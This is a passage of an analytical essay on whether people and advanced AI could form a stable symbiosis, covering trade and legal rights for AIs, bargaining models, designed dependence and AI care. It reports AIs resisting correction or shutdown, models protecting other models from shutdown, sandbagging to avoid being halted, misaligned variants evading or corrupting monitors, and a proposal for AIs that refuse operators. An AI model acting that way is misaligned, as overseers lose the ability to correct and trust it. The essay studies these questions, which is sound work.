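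All this weakens the gloomy predictions as well as the hopeful ones. No law of nature requires AI to become the nucleus and people the mitochondria. Developers can also retrain a partner that behaves badly, which no host in nature can do. But Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do, because it can inherit improvements acquired in use without waiting for lucky mutations. A partnership between people and AI might have only years to settle into a stable form, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium had an enormous number of generations.

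The biggest difference is that an AI model can be copied. A mitochondrion shares its cell's fate because it has nowhere else to go, but a model can run for millions of users at once and is almost unaffected if one of them dies or goes bankrupt. It spreads to new users much like the amoeba bacteria that had to find new hosts, and symbionts that spread this way tend to become more harmful. Customers can leave a bad product, which is a form of partner choice, and developers can withdraw one, which is a sanction. Both depend on someone noticing the harm, whereas inheritance aligned the interests of cell and mitochondrion automatically. Some proposals try to copy endosymbiosis, and they would have to reproduce this automatic alignment. To tie an AI to its user as closely as a mitochondrion to its cell, a developer would have to prevent it from running anywhere else, and so give up the backups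 and mass distribution that make AI cheap.

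## Would an AI that no longer needed people still deal fairly with them?

An AI that neither needed people nor cared about them would have little reason to leave them as well off as they were before it existed. It might do so anyway if people could still hurt it badly, or if it wanted nothing they had. But people, unlike mitochondria, can make contracts, pass laws and own property, and several writers think these abilities would protect people even from an AI with very different goals.

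### The case for trade and law

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) wrote *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in response to technologists who felt certain that AI would put a lot of people out of work. In the 2026 repost of the essay, he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs if it did.

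His reason is comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than somebody else. The opportunity cost is the value of whatever one gives up to do the task. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. Smith adds that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and the opportunity cost of using it for lesser tasks would keep rising.

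The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. Smith's main candidate is computing power, which human brains do not use.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein apply the same idea to the risk of war between people and AIs. Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company will want to shut it down or retrain it if their goals differ. The AI will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein give the conflict illustrative payoffs that make it a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

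A contract between humans and AIs not to fight would be useless, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a vaccine formula for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking at the start.

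Property would also give AIs something to lose. An AI with savings and customers has reason to fear a fine, while one that already expects to be shut down does not. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own capabilities without human oversight. They would not grant AIs a right to reproduce or broad privacy rights.

Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these conflicts have similar abilities, so the evidence is more relevant to a period of roughly human-level AI than to what comes after it.

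Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they care much more about low prices, good company and safety from theft than about whether the locals share their values. He argues that if robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they already owned, even if their labour lost its value. The idea is appealing because an AI that robbed people would be breaking a rule that protects its own property from other AIs.

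In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) also favours legal rights for AIs. He gives the example of an AI with roughly human abilities that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could be deactivated for theft or violence, which would mean fewer paperclips, whereas with the right to own property it could simply buy or make them. Barnett thinks most AIs with alien goals would be in this position. According to Mohseni, he has also argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, and that people who care only about consumption would take little to satisfy.

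### How long trade stays worthwhile

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required, but that holds only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. An AI that saw a 0.1 per cent chance at each trade that the trading would stop would value the whole series at 3,000, and could do better by attacking a peaceful partner. The numbers are invented, so the threshold shouldn't be taken literally, but the example shows that the incentive for peace depends on how long the AI expects people to be worth trading with.

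A foreseeable end to trade would be worse, because if both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would gain by attacking then. Each would therefore also gain by attacking one trade earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires a series of trades with no fixed end. Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, since a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a public signal that people intend to trade.

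They also limit the argument to AIs of moderate power, which have something to gain from people and something to fear from them. For AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves, they write that granting or withholding rights makes no difference: "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI could do this, because its weapons would have to work before people could even destroy the resources it wanted. But they acknowledge that an AI of moderate power might use its rights to become that powerful, and the duties they propose are meant to prevent this.

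Barnett's paperclip example has the same limit, since he specifies an AI of roughly human ability. A commenter on his post objected that any AI will look for ways to break the law if it would profit from doing so. The commenter imagines an AI that could expect to double its wealth by causing a pandemic that killed the people mismanaging a contract, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. In theory both sides would do better to negotiate, but here the deal would be extortion, and the same AI or another one could repeat the demand five minutes later. Barnett had argued that war and crime come from bad incentives and failures to bargain, not simply from different values. That seems right about people, but his proposal still depends on courts and police that can catch AIs, and so on how capable the AIs are.

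Comparative advantage also does not guarantee any minimum wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. In Smith's example, the human doctor is the right choice for the appointment, but an hour of her work is worth only $200. If the land and energy that support her for that hour could earn $300 in a data centre, the data centre will outbid her for them.

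This is roughly what happened to working horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, yet the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, according to figures Mohseni cites. Smith explains that the main problem was that stables took up urban land and horses took a lot of human time, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Feed mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. People still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that they keep far fewer, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

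Smith thinks energy is the resource that people and AI would compete for. If more energy could simply be turned into more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He gives a milder precedent from the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short. Salib and Goldstein reach the same exception with a different argument. They argue that an AI short of chips gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people do not run on chips, but an AI short of energy would do the job itself, because it would use less energy than a human worker.

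Energy may not be the only bottleneck. Smith mentions Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have not changed much. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve, and he now describes the essay as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres can take. Horses had no such protection, because they owned nothing and had no vote. But people's safety would then depend on political power, which comparative advantage does not guarantee they would keep.

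### A peaceful deal can still be a bad one

Salib and Goldstein mostly compare peace with war, and usually find peace better for both sides. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting and should prefer a deal that gives it more. If the AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from a war and people could expect 4 per cent. Both sides would still do better with a deal, but people might get little more than 4 per cent.

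Mohseni's pre-AI baseline identifies deals like this. The model treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources, which stands for everything there is to divide. It assumes only that AIs behave as if they pursue goals, not that they have feelings or desires.

| Quantity | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|
| Human share, x | The fraction of all resources that people get; the AI gets the rest |
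| Capability, κ | How much of its own goal the AI can achieve per unit of resources |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without people's help, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment, α | The weight the AI gives to people's payoff instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
| Pre-AI baseline | What people had when they held all the resources and there was no AI |
| Disagreement point | What each side gets if they fail to reach a deal |

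Bargaining guarantees people only the disagreement point, which is what they would end up with if no deal were reached. That would be less than they already had if a failed deal led to a war in which they lost some of it, or if an AI then outbid them for land and energy.

For calculations, Mohseni sets the human payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the resources people have and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, s and x are both 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, s rises to 10 and people reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources (x = 0.1).

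#### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI that gives people's welfare no weight has an α of 0. With people's help, it gives up the share x and achieves κ(1 − x). Without their help, it keeps everything but is less productive, and achieves κθ. It gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it would give up is a share of 1 − θ.

People need more than 10 per cent to end up better off than before AI. Exchange can therefore be enough only while θ is below 0.9, provided that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than 10 per cent. At a θ of 0.8, the AI would offer up to 20 per cent, so both could gain from a deal. At 0.95, it would offer at most 5 per cent, and people would get about 62 per cent of their pre-AI payoff.

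Capability does not appear in this condition, because κ multiplies both what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them. An AI could become a thousand times more capable and still be willing to give people the same share, as long as it remained just as dependent on them. Comparative advantage is not enough to satisfy the condition. If people have anything useful to sell, θ is below 1, but 1 − θ must be larger than the share they need to live as well as they did before.

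Even if an AI depends fully on people, that is not enough to ensure fair treatment when the AI has all the bargaining power. Suppose that sustaining human labour takes 5 per cent of resources, and that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if no deal were reached. The AI would offer them only the 5 per cent. They would accept, because accepting gives them a payoff of 0.39 and refusing gives them 0.32. They would then be worse off than before AI, even though the AI could achieve nothing without them.

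Dependence therefore protects people less than the 0.9 threshold suggests. Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. Resources there become three times as productive in human hands, so exchange could in principle protect people until θ reaches about 0.67, but it stops protecting them at only about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but the deal actually reached left people above the baseline, without help from alignment, in only 37 per cent. Those percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

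If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, competition could push the human share up to 1 − θ, though that ceiling still falls as people become less necessary. But if an AI can buy the same input from several groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5 per cent of the population who control what the AI depends on stay above their baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to have an α of 0.81 even when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the two groups were alike in both respects, the gap would disappear at a θ of 0.5.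 But the assumption is plausible, and it means that people could be doing well on average while most of them were not.

#### What an independent AI would have to care about

When θ reaches 1, exchange cannot keep people above the baseline, so any mutualism depends on the AI's concern for them. If the AI leaves people the share x they need, they get a payoff of 0.63 and the AI achieves κx less of its own goal. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × κx.

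If resources are ten times as productive in human hands, x is 0.1. If κ is 10, the AI gives up one unit of its goal, and α has to be above about 0.61. If κ is 1,000, it gives up 100 units, and α has to be above about 0.99. These lower bounds hold however the gains are split. As κ grows, the requirement rises toward 1, or perfect alignment, whatever units are chosen for the two payoffs. But Mohseni warns that a specific figure such as 0.9 has meaning only relative to those units, so it does not describe a level of alignment that anyone could test for in a real model.

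An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Suppose it learned to value a measure of human welfare, but only half of that measure depended on how people were really doing. An α of 0.9 would then have the same effect as an α of about 0.82.

#### When less caring AIs take over

So far we have assumed a single AI with fixed goals, but developers copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time. Mohseni supposes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves some share to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless someone catches it. The misaligned variant's expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fraction of its resources it then loses. It spreads if that penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away.

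If aligned AIs leave people a tenth of their resources and a detected cheat loses half of its own, monitors have to catch at least one cheat in five to stop cheats from gaining an advantage. The penalty resembles the sanctions that legumes impose on bacteria. That catch rate seems manageable with honest monitors, but the monitors may themselves be AIs, some of them misaligned. Suppose only the aligned ones monitor honestly, and that they would catch 90 per cent of cheats if all the monitors were aligned. Misaligned variants then die out as long as they make up less than about 78 per cent of the population. If fully aligned monitors would catch only 25 per cent of cheats, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, and above it the misaligned variants take over.

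One very well-aligned AI would not solve this, contrary to a suggestion by Cappelen and colleagues. Each AI that cares about people benefits when another AI supports those people, so the AIs that care most end up providing the support and grow more slowly. If even one AI with some resources is less aligned than required, the human share eventually drops to the baseline level or lower.

### Would the AI want what people have?

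The requirement of near-perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with what that unit is worth to people. A standard argument, that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, supports part of this premise, but the claim that their value keeps rising with capability is an assumption.

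Whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability makes a large difference. In the same set of trials, 42 per cent of cases needed an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when that value grew, and none did when it stayed fixed. Keeping the value fixed also lowered the typical α required from 0.98 to 0.51 in cases where independence, bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to people were all high. An AI with modest ambitions would still need to care about people, but not almost exclusively.

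Economic growth could also help, because if AI makes the economy enormous, people might live as well as before on a tiny fraction of it. If human productivity rises in step with the AI's capability (s = κ), the share that people need shrinks as fast as the AI's use for it grows. In the model's limit of full AI bargaining power, the required α then stays near 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. This is the best reply to the claim that only perfect alignment will do. But 0.73 is still far from 0, and growth doesn't give an indifferent AI any reason to leave people even a tiny fraction. The amount of land, food and energy that a person needs also can't shrink forever.

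Barnett's argument is strongest if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep their baseline. Neither side would gain from the other, so the partnership would be over, but nobody would be worse off than before AI. This would be close to what Chalmers called isolation. Whether it could last depends on whether people and AI want the same physical things. An AI could harm people without violence by outbidding them for land and electricity.

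People may also want more than consumption. An AI could leave them alone without letting them correct it, and an AI with a goal of its own has a reason to resist correction. Mohseni shows that an AI must be somewhat aligned to accept correction, even when its own goal is limited. Suppose people care equally about consumption and control, and that full control would give them an even chance of correcting an AI that would otherwise achieve everything it wants. The AI would accept their control only if α were at least 0.5. If they were certain to correct it, α would have to be about 0.67. More effective oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, which matters for the test of whether people keep a say.

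### Would people still have leverage?

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. To become fully independent, it would have to do all the work that people do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing, from raw materials to working chips. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, θ might never reach 1. Salib and Goldstein think that people could outperform AI at an odd assortment of jobs for longer than most expect, perhaps because some training data is hard to get or because robot hands are clumsier than human ones. These are reasons to expect a slower change, but it would be rash to rely on them permanently.

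People could also keep leverage by being able to do damage. In the example where they need a tenth of resources, they could keep that share if they could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI would otherwise achieve, even if it neither needed them nor cared about them. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. But people's ability to do damage would have to grow with the AI. An attack that would destroy 20 per cent of its output today would destroy only 2 per cent once that output had grown tenfold. And an AI restrained only by this threat would be better off without people, so it would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

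### Can institutions replace leverage?

Most people in rich countries rely on courts, police and governments to protect what they own, and a person who can no longer work usually keeps their house. Hanson's proposal extends this arrangement to all of humanity. If the arrangement is strong enough, people may keep their property even when they have nothing left to sell.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Mohseni summarises their argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers and customers. Once AI can replace people in these roles, these institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI rebels. Mohseni adds that political scientists have found that states which depend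 little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Such states can still be generous, but their citizens have fewer ways to make them so.

This worry applies even if AI never has goals of its own. The stronger party in the model would then be the people who control the AI, and α would measure how much they care about everyone else. The same worry applies to Smith's confidence that governments would stop AI from taking too much energy, which assumes that governments would still have to answer to people whose work they no longer needed.

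Hanson would answer that AIs need law for their own dealings, so it would survive whether or not they needed people. That law may well survive, but it need not cover people. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their assets. Portugal had property law, and these merchants were so useful that their loss damaged the country's trade. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. So robbing one group harmed others, as Hanson's argument predicts, but not enough to stop the robbery. People living on investments would be easier to exclude than those merchants were, because their disappearance would do less harm to trade.

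Someone also has to enforce the law. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. If it is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them, and a built-in constraint is a kind of alignment. Hanson could fairly reply that making an AI reliably obey the law is a much more modest goal than making it share human values, and perhaps an easier one. But a commenter on his post asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. Law might therefore reduce how much alignment people need, but they would still need some.

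### Bargaining before the leverage runs out

If people's position is going to weaken, they should try to settle the terms early. But an AI that expects to become stronger cannot easily promise to honour today's terms later. Mohseni models this problem with two periods. After the first, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when another deal would have left both sides better off than halting.

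In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in this way in 65 per cent of the possible later situations when α is 0. The figure rises to 86 per cent when α is 0.8, because the moderately aligned AI is still weak enough in the first period to leave people all the resources, so they have more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts disappear only once α is above about 0.995. Partial alignment might therefore make people more reluctant to continue, and reasonably so.

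People also have to know when to halt, and an AI may have a reason to hide how capable it is. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and the AI expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by hiding its ability. Mohseni finds that all highly capable AIs then hide their ability, as long as they are not too common, including the aligned ones that value being allowed to continue. Tests would then fail to reveal capability when people most needed to know it, and catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that its goals were bad. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

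Mohseni advises against any rule that halts AI for its capability alone, since that would reward hiding capabilities, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people. Any mechanism for binding an AI to future terms should be built while people can still refuse to continue, and it would have to hold even if the AI later became able to outthink whoever enforces it.

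## Can mutual dependence or care be built into AI?

Developers could make AI depend on people for a while, and they may be able to make it care about people. But nobody has shown how to make that dependence or care last once an AI can manage without people and change itself. Several writers have tried to design a symbiosis instead of waiting for one to evolve. Some would keep AI dependent on people, while others would shape its goals.

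### AI that can refuse its operators

Simon Friederich, the philosopher who wrote about domesticated AI with Boudry, argues that liberal democracies should aim for symbiosis rather than alignment. Like many researchers, he uses "alignment" narrowly to mean that an AI tries to do what its operators want. By this definition, an AI that helped a general stage a coup would be aligned if the general was its operator.

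Friederich fears this kind of obedience. Whoever controlled a very capable and obedient AI could use it as a weapon more precise than a nuclear arsenal, or to run a dictatorship that no rival could overthrow. A dictator might also delegate so much to the AI that it ended up in charge. Friederich thinks the danger from disobedient AI would mostly pass once engineers learned to make AI obey, but the danger from obedient AI would last as long as the AI did, because good operators can turn bad or be replaced by worse ones. Laws about who may use the AI would be weak protection, because it would be like an army that puts its leader's wishes above the constitution.

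He therefore wants AI systems with enough goals of their own to resist takeover by any individual or small group, and to ensure that newer systems do too. He models them on institutions that outlive the people who run them, such as constitutional courts and universities with academic freedom. The systems would probably develop other preferences, perhaps about how markets should work or whether people should live in big cities. People would voluntarily go along with these preferences in return for the AI's help, which makes the arrangement a symbiosis.

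This arrangement depends entirely on the AI's own values. Friederich accepts that people who use "alignment" more broadly might call it alignment. They would have a point, because somebody still has to give the AI the right values, and if they get them wrong, they can't rely on it to obey them instead. The AI would also have to distinguish attempts to seize control of it from attempts to repair it. It might mistake engineers correcting a flaw in its goals for usurpers, or believe usurpers who claimed to be doing the same. Courts make similar mistakes, but they rely on other people to carry out their rulings, while a very capable AI might be able to act on its decisions alone.

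Friederich suggests that AI systems would have less reason to hide their preferences if developers didn't demand complete obedience. He compares this to a finding that children in punitive schools lie more. Relaxing that demand could lead AIs to reveal harmless quirks, but an AI whose goals would horrify its developers would still have strong reason to hide them.

His plan also has a timing problem. It works best if democracies build such AI first and then attract other countries to join, but he names racing as a main cause of catastrophic misalignment. He has since come to think that AI development may have to slow down radically.

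### Making each side need the other

An essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, proposes designing AI to need people. Its model is the cell and the mitochondrion, which it describes as sharing power, although the mitochondrion ended up subordinate. The essay compares five long-term roles for AI: adversary, slave, isolated mind, god and partner. It argues that only partnership can both last and keep people as real participants.

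The essay proposes several ways to make the partnership hard to break. No model or organisation could move money, launch weapons or run infrastructure without cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems running different code. Training would let an AI earn high reward only with regular feedback from a wide range of people with veto power. AIs would get much of their ability from decades of private data about particular groups of people, so an AI that abandoned those people would become less capable. Competition among many AI systems would keep any one from taking over.

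Requiring multiple approvals is a sensible safeguard because it makes a single failure less likely to be fatal. But it creates a much weaker bond than the one between a cell and its mitochondria, because an AI that got around the approvals would be freer than before. Needing private data ties an AI more tightly to its sources, but only while it needs fresh data, since it can keep what it has already collected.

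The essay's case against other roles for AI also counts against partnership. It rejects the slave and isolated roles because organisations that give their AI more freedom will outcompete those that don't, but the same competition would put organisations that wait for human approval at a disadvantage. It accepts that rule by a godlike AI could be stable from the machines' side, and rejects it because people would lose their power. That is a good reason to dislike this future, but it doesn't make partnership more stable.

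### Would machines need a living planet?

A dependence that nobody had to enforce would be harder to escape. James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, thought one would arise naturally. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would come to think thousands of times faster than people but would still want to preserve organic life, because it keeps the planet cool. He argued that on a planet covered in oceans, electronic and organic life have almost the same upper temperature limit, about 50°C, because hotter conditions would be destructively corrosive, even though electronics can work at temperatures that would kill a person.

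Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, two writers on AI risk, also start from the physical needs of machines but reach the opposite conclusion. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI that can maintain and reproduce its own hardware will come in many variants.
2. Variants that change their surroundings in ways that help them last and spread will become more common, whatever goals their designers had.
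3. The conditions that suit the making and running of machines are toxic to organic life.
4. No control system can foresee and correct all of these changes, so the surroundings eventually become lethal to people.

This argument does not require the AI to be hostile. Its third step has some obvious support, since melting silicon for chips takes more than 1,400°C, chip factories use highly poisonous gases, and the oxygen we breathe corrodes many metals.

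The two views differ on how far the needs of machines and living things overlap. Lovelock shows at most that they overlap on temperature. Even then, the machines would need the plants and microbes that affect the climate, but not people. They might also find another way to cool the planet, such as shading it from space, just as the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to make iron-sulphur clusters.

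Landry and Ellen are more persuasive about the harm that could happen despite good intentions, but the fourth step of their argument is too strong. Factories already keep their furnaces and gases behind walls, and machines could build in deserts or in orbit. For people to die out, the machine economy would have to spread nearly everywhere with nobody able or willing to contain it. That could happen if AIs competed for growth, but Landry and Ellen don't show that it must. Sharing an environment with machines therefore doesn't guarantee either safety or extinction, and much depends on whether the machines care what happens to us.

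### People as part of an AI's identity

*Eigenism* proposes that an AI might protect people it no longer needed if it counted them as part of itself. Its author, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier argued that natural selection would make AIs selfish, and he now hopes to make an AI's self-interest include people.

Hendrycks treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information, such as its memories, skills and values. Other beings can carry parts of that pattern. The AI judges an outcome by taking each being's wellbeing (w), multiplying it by that being's connectedness to the pattern (c) and adding up the results:

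S = Σ c × w

A piece of information counts for less when many beings carry it. In the simplest version of the formula, all the active carriers split the credit equally.

Suppose an AI's private history with a woman called Ana makes up 10 per cent of its pattern, and only the two of them carry it. Each gets half the credit, so Ana's connectedness is 0.05. If a company then copies that history into a million other running AIs, her connectedness falls to about one ten-millionth. Hendrycks therefore describes personalisation and privacy as safety properties. He thinks a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike is dangerous, because it could destroy any of them without losing part of itself.

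If many AIs had bonds like this, an attack on humanity would also be an attack on parts of those AIs, and Hendrycks expects they would unite to defend their people. An AI that discarded a weak partner would also look untrustworthy to other AIs, since they will all be outdated one day. In the longer term, he imagines communities that preserve and restore old minds, human and artificial, and favour those that looked after others. Each generation would have a reason to keep up the practice because it might need the same help later.

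By this arithmetic, an AI that was better off than Ana would gain from her death. If she dies, the AI still has its own record of their history and becomes the only carrier, so her 0.05 passes to the AI. The AI's total then changes by 0.05 times the difference between its wellbeing and hers. Hendrycks uses the same reasoning in an appendix to show why a flourishing community loses by adding a huge number of barely happy strangers. The part of the pattern that exists only in Ana protects her, but that part would be small if the AI had a good memory.

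Another appendix gives extra weight to carriers who can't be replaced. But it bases that weight on how much of what they share could not be reconstructed, so good records weaken this protection too. Hendrycks concedes that there may be a better measure of connectedness. Dropping the penalty for shared information would remove the odd result about Ana's death, but then a million copies of the AI would each count in full and together far outweigh her.

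An AI's closest relatives are other AIs. *Eigenism* cites experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. This supports the idea that AIs can care about what resembles them, but it is hardly reassuring for people. Hendrycks also expects an AI of this kind to resist updates that would erase its memories or change its core pattern. He sees that as an improvement on an AI that resists every shutdown. But if the AI's core values turned out to be wrong, it would resist the most important corrections.

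### Care for others in general

Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants AI to care about others more generally and wants people to change as well. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines outside oversight with concern for others that comes from within the AI. For oversight, automated tests would find and explain where the AI's values differ from human ones, and people would make the final decisions.

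To build inner concern, developers would first give the AI a sense of itself, including its experiences and the effects of its actions. The AI would then use that sense to work out what others feel, and come to care about them. This approach is modelled on the evolution of morality in mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and groups. Zeng and colleagues want to start while AI is still controllable, much as parents start with a young child. They cite early work with agents that put others' interests ahead of their own in dilemmas, though these agents are a long way from a superintelligence that does so.

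The plan relies on both human oversight and the AI's care for people, each meant to make up for the other's weaknesses. Overseers can't follow everything a superintelligence does, so it also needs to care. It needs overseers because an AI that understands minds could use that skill to manipulate people. But an AI that understood people well and didn't care about them would be the most likely to fool its overseers, and then both safeguards would fail at once. Giving an AI a sense of self could also give it interests of its own to defend.

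*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, an earlier document by Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), sets out duties for people as well as AIs. AIs should match or exceed people in empathy, obey the law and protect their own existence only in ways that don't endanger others. People should respect AIs' privacy when human safety isn't at stake, and should not threaten the survival of AIs as a group unless AIs pose an extreme risk to human existence. People and AIs would keep revising these values together. Zeng and colleagues say that harmony is not guaranteed, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

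If people and AI both revise their values, success is harder to recognise, because an AI could reach agreement by persuading people to want less. The human veto is a safeguard only if the AI has not already persuaded the people who use it. In the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng notes that human minds change much more slowly than AI, which seems a good reason to have the AI do most of the adapting.

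In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Xia proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, the podcast's host favours "mutual alignment", in which people also learn to care properly for AIs. If AIs can suffer, people should do this anyway, but it will keep people safe only from AIs that return good treatment.

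#### Sutskever and the problem of numbers

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, has a simpler goal. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says companies should build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this may be easier than making AI care about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he thinks this is why human empathy extends to animals.

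The comparison with animals is not very encouraging. People feel for animals and still keep billions of them on farms, and Sutskever acknowledges that this empathy may not be strong enough. His argument also depends on the AI being sentient, which is uncertain. An AI that isn't sentient would have no feelings from which to understand anyone else's.

Patel objects that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them. If 8 billion people lived alongside 8 trillion sentient AIs, people would make up about 0.1 per cent of the beings such an AI cared about. Sutskever agrees that his criterion may not be the best one if the aim is for people to control the future.

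How bad this would be depends on what caring involves. An AI that wanted as much total wellbeing as possible might replace people with minds that were happier or needed fewer resources. Hendrycks makes the same complaint about utilitarianism. An AI that refused to kill or rob any sentient being would protect people however few they were. Even then, people would be a tiny minority in any vote or division of scarce resources, so they could survive and live well but have little say.

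Sutskever mainly replies that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he doesn't know how to do it. He warns that a powerful enough AI could produce results we would dislike if it single-mindedly pursued even something as sensible as care for sentient life. He thinks things could go well for "quite some time" if the first several very powerful systems cared about sentient life. For the longer term, he reluctantly suggests that people become part AI.

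### What would a devoted AI do for us?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks what serving people would involve for an AI that wanted to do so and was as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He imagines humans devoted to ants and describes seven versions of their lives. The ants give nothing in return, so this is service, not mutualism. Conitzer leaves out merger and assumes that the ants have managed to make the humans serve them.

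In the first version, the humans do only jobs that ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop medicine, so when a disease arrives, the colonies collapse. Three other versions let the humans study the world but restrict what they do with their knowledge. In one, they identify a deadly fungus but go on with their usual tasks. In another, they may only give information, but they can't explain infection to an ant. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug.

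Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. If they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, they breed them on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies to be speared. If they must protect the ant hill exactly as it is, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the final version, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what an ant would want in that case, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

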